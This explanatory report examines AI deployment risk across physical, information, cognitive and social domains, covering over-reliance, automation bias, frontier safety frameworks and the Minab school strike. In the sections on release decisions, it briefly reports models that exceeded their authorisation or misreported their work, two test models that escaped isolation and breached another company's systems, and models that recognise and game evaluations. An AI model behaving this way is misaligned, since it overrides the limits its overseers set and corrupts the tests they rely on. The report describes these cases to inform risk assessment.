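# Assessing AI deployment risk beyond the model: physical, information, cognitive and social domains, and human over-reliance

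## AI deployment risk, the four domains and over-reliance

AI deployment risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system as people use it in a particular setting. This definition adapts a general one in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. A model evaluation measures only what a model can do or how it responds, away from its real users and setting. NIST warned that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation. It added that a company deploying someone else's model may not realise that its use carries risks the developer did not foresee.

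A translation app might get one sentence in a hundred wrong both when a tourist uses it to read a restaurant menu and when a nurse uses it to write instructions for a patient going home with blood-thinning tablets. A model evaluation would show the same error rate for both uses, but the risks differ. In the restaurant, an error usually means an unexpected dish. In the hospital, the app might leave the English word "once" untranslated in "once a day", and a Spanish reader would read it as "eleven". The harm in the hospital is more severe, and an error is more likely to lead to it, because the nurse cannot read the translation and the patient takes it home, whereas a waiter can correct a wrong order.

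Risk depends on the user as well as the setting. A diner with a nut allergy runs a different risk from others at the table who read the same translated menu. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models of the time, and had another model score the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. When the scoring model had no information about the user, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". When it was given a profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, the score held or rose slightly. The researchers did not validate the scoring model against human experts at scale, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Newer models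 have since replaced all three, but better answers would not remove the differences between users.

Records of actual harm also give some support for looking beyond the model. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, and coded where each harm arose. They placed 1,107 in the system's own capabilities, 472 in its interaction with people and 315 in its wider effects on society. Capabilities were the largest source, which is a good reason to keep testing models, but about two in five incidents arose elsewhere. Company filings also omitted the type of risk more often in those incidents. They did not mention it before or after the event in 58% of the interaction cases and 60% of the societal ones, compared with 44% of the capability cases. These proportions are rough because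 incident databases depend on press coverage and language models did the coding.

Factors beyond the model play an even larger part in incidents involving children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 such incidents and traces the dominant patterns to deployment context, institutional practice, interaction design and misuse. In one of its examples, a school deploys a model without age-appropriate settings, and the model could do severe harm there even if it passed every benchmark.

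### The four domains

Dividing the setting into parts helps show where else to look. The four domains used here come from American military writing on networked operations, which began with three and later added the social domain, according to the National Research Council's *Network Science* (2005). The definitions below use the hospital as the example and stay close to those in Collier, Panwar and colleagues' *Security Metrics in Industrial Control Systems* (2015).

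- **Physical domain:** the equipment, sites and bodies that a system acts on or depends on. On the ward these include the phone, the wireless network, the tablets and the patient's body.
- **Information domain:** the data that describe the physical domain, and how people and machines store them and pass them on. The prescription record belongs here, and so does the translated sheet. The translation model does its work in this domain.
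- **Cognitive domain:** how people perceive, judge and decide with that information. The nurse has to decide whether to hand over a sheet that she cannot read, and the patient may or may not find eleven tablets odd.
- **Social domain:** the organisations, rules and relationships through which people make decisions and carry them out. Examples are the hospital's rule on when to call an interpreter, the budget for interpreters, and the question of who answers for a mistake.

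The hospital could stop the "once" error in any of the four domains. A pharmacist could pack one tablet for each day. The ward could keep a list of dosing phrases already checked by a translator, the nurse could ask the patient to show how many tablets to take, or the hospital could require an interpreter for every high-risk drug. None of these measures changes the model. The domains overlap, because asking the patient to demonstrate depends on the nurse's judgement, but whether she has time depends on staffing.

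### Over-reliance and automation bias

Much of the risk in the cognitive domain depends on how much people rely on the system. Over-reliance means accepting AI output or help when one's own judgement or another source would have been better. A nurse who hands over the faulty sheet when an interpreter is free nearby is over-relying on the app. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that was right. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which requires being able to tell the difference.

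The comparison with an alternative is an important part of the definition. If no interpreter is available and the patient must leave, using the app may be the nurse's best choice, even if it makes a mistake. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers had a better option, because a search for the cases would have shown that the citations were false.

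Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person in a hurry, for example, may accept output without trusting it much. The researchers also distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from dependence, a lasting pattern of letting the system replace one's own thinking. Either can occur without the other, so counting how often people use an assistant does not measure how well they use it.

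Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, is one cause of over-reliance, along with simpler ones such as lack of time. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In one experiment, all the pilots who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, they insisted that they would only have reduced the engine to idle. This suggests that people's accounts of how they would respond to a machine's advice are a poor guide to their behaviour.

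### Bainbridge's ironies and the out-of-the-loop problem

A common response to the risk of machine error is to keep a person in charge who can step in. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic argument that this is harder than it looks. It deals with chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, including the rare emergencies.

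Those emergencies demand skills that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has long only monitored the process may control it like a novice. Knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators usually take over when something is already wrong, and Bainbridge concluded that they then need more skill than average. She also noted that this loss of skill would be delayed in many control rooms of the time, because the first generation of supervisors had learned by running the plant by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

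Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The problem is worse where designers installed a computer because it decides better than a person. The operator cannot check each decision in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

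Bainbridge's proposed remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. She acknowledged that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

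Later researchers called the drop in performance that automation causes in its supervisors the "out-of-the-loop problem". It can leave them unable to take over when the system fails. The researchers attribute it partly to lost skill and partly to lost situation awareness, which is a current grasp of what the system is doing and why. Awareness can lapse much faster than skill. Bainbridge had already described operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers worked with a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft. When it failed near the end, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they handled the traffic manually. Expertise doesn't fade in a single session, so inattention or lost awareness is a more likely cause. Researchers have since looked for evidence of gradual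 skill loss in colonoscopy and flying.

Bainbridge's argument was based on plants where failures were rare and the screen hardly changed. Someone using a chatbot reads a new answer every minute, and if one in ten is wrong, they have frequent reason to stay alert. But as models improve and errors become rarer, the user's position becomes more like the plant operator's, and the argument applies more closely. For example, a nurse whose app has been right for six months has little reason to stop and check the next sheet.

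### A hundred cases

The success rate of a person working with AI is a poor measure of reliance, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. Assume also that a user who rejects a wrong answer replaces it with the right one, and a user who rejects a right answer ends up wrong.

The user in the first row of the table accepts every answer, catches none of the 10 errors and scores 90. The selective user catches 4 errors and wrongly rejects 3 correct answers, which gives 87 + 4 = 91. The independent user catches 9 errors but wrongly rejects 9 correct answers, which gives 81 + 9 = 90. The last column applies the same rates of catching and rejecting to a weaker assistant that is right only 70 times.

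| User | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Score, assistant right on 90 | Score, assistant right on 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Selective | 4 of 10 | 3 of 90 | 91 | about 80 |
| Independent | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90 | 90 |

With the better assistant, the scores of three users who behave quite differently are within one point of each other. The independent user is right nine times in ten whatever the assistant answers, and so gains nothing from using it. The user who accepts every answer has the same score but no protection if the assistant gets worse, for example because the hospital starts using it for a language it handles badly.

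In general, the score is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c, where p is the share of cases the assistant gets right, r is the share of its right answers that the user rejects, and c is the share of its errors that the user catches. Checking the answers beats accepting them all only if (1 − p)c is larger than pr. If the assistant is 90% accurate, c must be more than nine times r. At 99% accuracy, c must be more than 99 times r, and the selective user would do worse on average than someone who accepts everything.

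Checking can still be worthwhile with a very good assistant, because an average treats all mistakes alike. At 99% accuracy, the selective user's checks are worthwhile once a missed error does a little over eight times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer. A missed error on a menu rarely does that much harm. With blood thinners, a missed error could put the patient back in hospital, while rejecting a correct sheet may require no more than a call to an interpreter.

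Researchers nonetheless measure accuracy more often than over-reliance or under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on human reliance on AI and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers, so they provide limited evidence about professionals such as hospital nurses.

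The experiments also count over-reliance in different ways. The older method counts every acceptance of a wrong answer, so the user who accepts everything, including ten wrong answers, has over-relied ten times. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter method, in which people give their own answer before they see the AI's advice, and only switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one are counted. If the user would have got six of the ten right alone, the count is six. When the person and the AI agree from the start, this method cannot show whether the person relied on the AI. Outside the laboratory, people seldom write down an answer before they ask for help, so the record this method needs usually does not exist.

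### What a release decision leaves open

Anyone deciding whether to release or adopt an AI system has to choose whether to assess the model alone or also the equipment, data, human judgement and institutions around it. A wider assessment costs more and covers some things a developer has no access to. For example, the maker of the app does not know the hospital's interpreter budget.

Usage figures, accuracy and trust ratings are relatively easy to collect once people are using the system, but they are not enough to monitor reliance, because none of them shows whether users accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

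It is also uncertain whether resilience frameworks from other sectors fit AI. Resilience is the ability to prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to adverse events. Planners in defence, disaster management and banking have worked on it for years, and AI researchers have begun to do so too. Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, made the resilience of society a separate research area because growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention was not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in disaster planning and health suggesting that resilience measures reduce vulnerability, but it describes current efforts for AI as uneven and largely untested.

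## Judging release by tests of the model

Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, decide whether to release a model by testing it and its safeguards. They publish their procedures as frontier safety frameworks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of the commitments are voluntary, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York.

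### From a named danger to a decision

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) into effect in July 2026. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats. The company deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

The procedure starts from a named danger, such as someone using a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. For each danger, Anthropic sets a threshold, usually a level of capability, at which it considers stronger protection necessary. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree or similar training make and use one that could cause catastrophic damage. The threshold for new weapons is higher, because the model would have to replace experts whom even a well-funded team would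 otherwise need to recruit, and of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world.

Anthropic then has to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. It calls for analysis and a strong argument for safety rather than tests fixed in advance, because it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show this. It acknowledges that developers may differ on what makes an argument good enough.

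A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards. For known weapons, these include classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from this screening, pays outsiders who find ways around its protections, and guards against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The last step is to decide whether to release the model. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. In them, it explains whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks.

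This leaves more to judgement than the original policy did. According to GovAI's analysis, Anthropic first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

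One of the thresholds also depends on how people use a model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if those systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Two copies of the same model could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold, depending on where they are deployed. But the threshold addresses sabotage by the system, whether deliberate or inadvertent, so the policy doesn't cover a nurse who accepts an ordinary translation error.

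### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI follows a similar sequence. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the dangers the company tracks. A risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Three areas met these criteria, namely biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

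On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security flaws and break into many well-defended systems with little human direction. OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. The company also planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated*.

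Later that month OpenAI decided against releasing a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explains in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain describes a trade-off between the two qualities. A developer can therefore withhold a model because of test results even when the decision doesn't involve a new danger threshold.

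OpenAI did release the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two areas. By then the company had changed its procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model from other systems and the live internet. As the model gains wider access, more depends on its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and on controls in the surrounding system.

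OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk of a system. They come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Unlike a list of scores, a safety case requires the company to connect its test results to a conclusion about risk.

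Over-reliance is not one of the tracked areas, and the five criteria help explain why. It can be severe, but it usually does damage gradually, and people can often correct it. It is also hard to measure, and it is not new, since Bainbridge described much of the problem in 1983. OpenAI could therefore apply its criteria correctly and never examine over-reliance under this framework. The company handles some slower harms elsewhere and tests separately for emotional reliance. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the criteria may change.

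### The case for testing the model

A developer has more direct control over its model than over a hospital that uses it. It can retrain the model, add a classifier or withhold the release. It can also run the same test on every new version and compare the results, ideally before the public has access. Correcting a fault in the model benefits every customer.

The argument for judging release by tests of the model is strongest for the gravest kinds of misuse. A model with too little knowledge of biology cannot give a person with no scientific training effective help with a pathogen, whatever the setting. If a model does have the knowledge, a hospital's careful use of it does not stop someone elsewhere from misusing it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a model-level safeguard can reduce several risks at once, because one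 model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. They also argue that, for the most severe harms, action by users or by companies that deploy the model would come too late or be too small.

The 272 experts surveyed largely agreed on who is responsible. On a scale from 1 to 5, developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the study's 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts judged them and AI users the most vulnerable.

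Records of harm also offer some support for this approach, since Allmendinger and colleagues traced more incidents to the capabilities of AI systems than to any other source. But testing can itself expose people to a model's risks, so tests of highly capable models need their own risk assessment. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

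The argument from capability is also much weaker for over-reliance. A translation app can leave "once" untranslated in a patient's instructions without having any dangerous capability. A better model would make such errors less often, but Bainbridge's argument suggests that people would also miss them more easily.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

A test of a model is useful for a release decision only if it provides evidence of how the model will behave after release. Bengio and colleagues report that such evidence has become harder to get because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Uncertainty can also make developers more careful. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help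 novices develop biological weapons.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with a threshold for automating AI research. In a February 2026 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

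The most direct comparison of tests with real use comes from OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), which studied models with high rates of "metagaming", or roughly, reasoning about the test itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect them to behave better when they notice a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test helped to rank the models, but it gave a poor estimate of how often any of them would ignore a warning. The ranking is enough for a company choosing between two models, but deciding whether a model is safe enough also requires the rate.

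Newer models may make this problem worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and he expects test results to become more misleading over time. OpenAI's comparison supports a narrower worry, because the tests made the models look worse than they were.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. When a model uses software tools, a second model simulates the tools' responses. These tests include the untidiness of real requests, but the original user is no longer there to respond. If the conversation came from the nurse's ward, a replay would show what a new model wrote but not whether she spotted the mistake or handed over the sheet.

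### The context gap

Even a test that perfectly predicted a model's behaviour would not answer that last question. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) raised this objection in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which divides evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects wider society. Most of the tests they reviewed covered only the first layer. They called the shortage of evidence on the other two the "context gap".

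A capability test of the translation app would measure the share of instructions it translates wrongly. An interaction study would observe nurses and patients using the app and count how many errors reached a patient unnoticed. To study the wider effects, researchers would have to follow the hospital for longer, perhaps to find out whether managers cut the interpreter budget once the app arrived. The second and third studies could find serious problems even if the app scored well on the capability test.

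The type of failure that matters can also change with the setting. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one vision model with two customers. A hospital uses it to diagnose skin cancer, and patients could be harmed if it is less accurate on darker skin. A retailer uses it to process returned goods, and could lose money if fraudsters learn to fool it. Neither customer trained the model, but each controls its own use of it.

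The objection has a practical limit, because a developer cannot study every hospital and shop that might use its model. OpenAI concedes that it cannot test a model in every possible environment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies but noted that NVIDIA and Cohere put more emphasis on risks in specific domains. A developer could reasonably test for dangers that arise wherever the model is used and leave a hospital to test for the rest. The hospital would then need enough information from the developer and someone on its staff who knows they are responsible for the testing.

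In 2024, NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that combines model testing with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and field testing, in which people use it as they ordinarily would. In one of the pilot's everyday tasks, an application had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot. Model testing could check its answers to prepared questions, red teamers could try to extract a spoiler, and field testing could show whether spoilers slipped out in normal conversation. Evaluators who test the same application in all three ways can find problems that appear only when people use it.

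Field testing still does not fully reproduce the conditions of deployment. A tester who reads a spoiler loses little and has no patient waiting, so the pilot's tasks are weak evidence of how a nurse would behave under pressure. They are more useful for working out how to run such tests before anyone tries them in settings where mistakes could do serious harm.

### Where experts rank over-reliance

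Interaction with users might deserve less attention at release if it causes little harm compared with other dangers. Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts gives mixed evidence on this. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with participants from 37 countries, and 214 people completed all three.

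The experts estimated the harm over the next five years from each risk in their areas of expertise. They spread 100 percentage points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most from the full list of 24.

"Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns. The study's other risk from human–computer interaction, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people handing key decisions to AI and losing control over their lives or becoming mentally weaker. It was not in the top five on either measure. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest average severity, each at 3.49 out of 5.

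The researchers suggest two explanations for the gap between eighth and 20th place. Risks outside an expert's own field may have seemed more striking, or the experts may have cared about harms that the severity scale did not fully capture. The second explanation is plausible because the scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and breaches of privacy, but had no separate category for lost skill, weakened judgement or emotional dependence. If the nurses on a ward gradually stopped checking translations, little would register on the scale until a patient was hurt. The researchers also caution that experts may picture the scale's thresholds more easily for security threats than for gradual social change.

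The category was also broader than over-reliance as defined here. It included emotional dependence, inappropriate relationships with AI, the exploitation of trust by criminals, and unsafe use in a medical emergency. An expert thinking of companion chatbots and one thinking of hospital software would have rated the same category with very different problems in mind. The experts judged the health care sector highly vulnerable to this risk, with a median rating of 4 out of 5.

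The experts on average put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 5% or more for all 24 risks, including the lowest-ranked, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce harm. These percentages should be treated with caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

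Over-reliance's low severity rank is a fair reason to test a model for weapons and cyberattack risks first. It does not justify leaving over-reliance out of a hospital's assessment, where the model's usefulness to a weapons maker is not the main concern. The experts considered developers most responsible, but the survey did not cover which measures work, so their view does not show that changing the model would reduce over-reliance.

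### What large companies acknowledge

If developers concentrate on catastrophic misuse, much of the remaining assessment falls to the organisations that adopt their models. Among US companies with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% by August, according to census figures that Saeri and colleagues cite in their company study.

That study examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find passages in which a company recognised any of the same 24 risks, and people checked the results. They also invited the companies to correct errors or supply missing documents, but only 16 replied.

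Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, the figure was an estimated 62% (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Over-reliance was not among the five, although any company can create that risk by giving its staff an AI assistant.

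Companies were more likely to mention a risk if the experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it, but even in sectors rated extremely vulnerable, most companies did not mention it. The companies with most responsibility for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it than others. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against human goals or values. Several leading developers were missing because they were not publicly listed when the researchers drew the sample.

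An acknowledgement is weak evidence of what a company does. The researchers counted any public statement that recognised a risk, even if the company described no response. A one-line mention of over-reliance in a bank's annual report would count, but training staff to check AI output would not if the bank published nothing about it. The figures therefore show how little an outsider can learn about companies' precautions, and may understate the precautions themselves.

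The researchers want companies to state which AI risks they face and how they address each one. They cite climate reporting as a precedent. After the United Kingdom required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. A similar rule for AI might prompt companies to look for over-reliance among their staff and customers. Emissions are measured in tonnes, but a company would have to choose how to measure over-reliance before reporting on it.

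## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from Palantir, to help select and manage its targets. Press reports citing unnamed officials attribute the strike partly to over-reliance on that software. They also describe failures in record-keeping, staffing and review that a model evaluation would not cover.

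### The deaths and the official record

There is no final count of the dead, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report. Iranian state media put the number at 168. Amnesty International UK's *USA/Iran* and O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) both give 156, and O'Connor counts 120 children among them. An internet blackout made early checks difficult, and the first official figures were inconsistent. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that Iran's judiciary announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120.

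O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had not published the findings of its inquiry by 26 November 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the inquiry on 13 March and promised to share the truth once investigators had it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. A general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, was to lead it. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress to publish. The Pentagon said in September that the investigation was continuing. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

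The main public official findings come from a United Nations fact-finding mission, a panel of independent experts that reported in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had hit the school and that the attack was a war crime. According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the United States had failed to update its targeting databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective. It called these failures reckless, not just negligent. The mission is not a court, and its report is not binding. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

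### Maven's role and the pace of the strikes

Most of what the public knows about AI's role in the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry described to reporters an accumulation of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision.

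Maven combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. According to the officials, the school site was still labelled as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when it entered the system with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. They did not explain how much the software and the staff using it each contributed to that recommendation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the operation. It also cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, who said that humans kept final authority over what to strike and when. None of this reporting shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

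It is also unclear which AI model, if any, processed the school's record. The Maven platform can run other companies' models, and it reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government acknowledged in a lawsuit that it used another model, xAI's Grok, for strikes on Iran. Amodei's uncertainty matters for release decisions because a developer that does not know what its model did in an operation cannot tell how carefully anyone checked the output.

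The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By the end of the first month the total was 13,000, an average of roughly 430 a day. These figures do not show how long anyone spent on each target, since staff can prepare a list in advance and work on many sites at once. According to the officials, staff in past conflicts took hours to draw up a list of proposed targets and assess how well they fitted the operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Staff could have used the time saved to check the sites, but the administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and the officials said its order shortened the time for finalising targets.

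### The building and its record

The physical facts are the best supported because outsiders can check them on commercial satellite images. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls. Just Security's *When intelligence fails*, a legal analysis, notes that the same block also contained buildings used by the Guard's navy, which were a lawful target. Planners therefore had to distinguish the school from the buildings around it.

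The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the compound. Some people dispute how civilian the site was. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News that the school served the children of Guard navy personnel and accused Iran of using them as shields. The UN mission found no evidence of military use. Zand's claim about the pupils, if true, would explain why the school stood beside a base, but not why the United States had listed it as part of the base.

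In the information domain, the reported failure is that the main US intelligence database was never updated to reflect the change. The officials said that an analyst noticed the alterations as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The UN mission's finding about databases is consistent with this account, although the mission had no access to the Pentagon's unpublished report.

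NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery in which the school did not appear. But an image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch, so the imagery may have been older than reported, or someone may have misread it. Newer images would fix the problem of outdated imagery but would not necessarily prevent a misreading.

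Palantir does not deny that the record was wrong, but says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

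### Reliance on Maven and time for review

The officials reported such a misunderstanding among some Centcom personnel, who expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on a target. It is unclear why they expected this. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made the kind of error of omission associated with automation bias. This would also be over-reliance, because recent satellite images were a better source on what stood at the site.

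After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the earlier version had a weaker check or none. If so, the personnel expected too much of Maven, and Palantir could still be right that the software worked as designed.

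The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the evidence about the building because it consists of what unnamed officials told reporters. Those officials may have reasons to spread the blame, and Palantir has a commercial reason to reject it. The Pentagon could settle part of the question. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target, but NDTV reported that the Pentagon refused to answer publicly because of the investigation.

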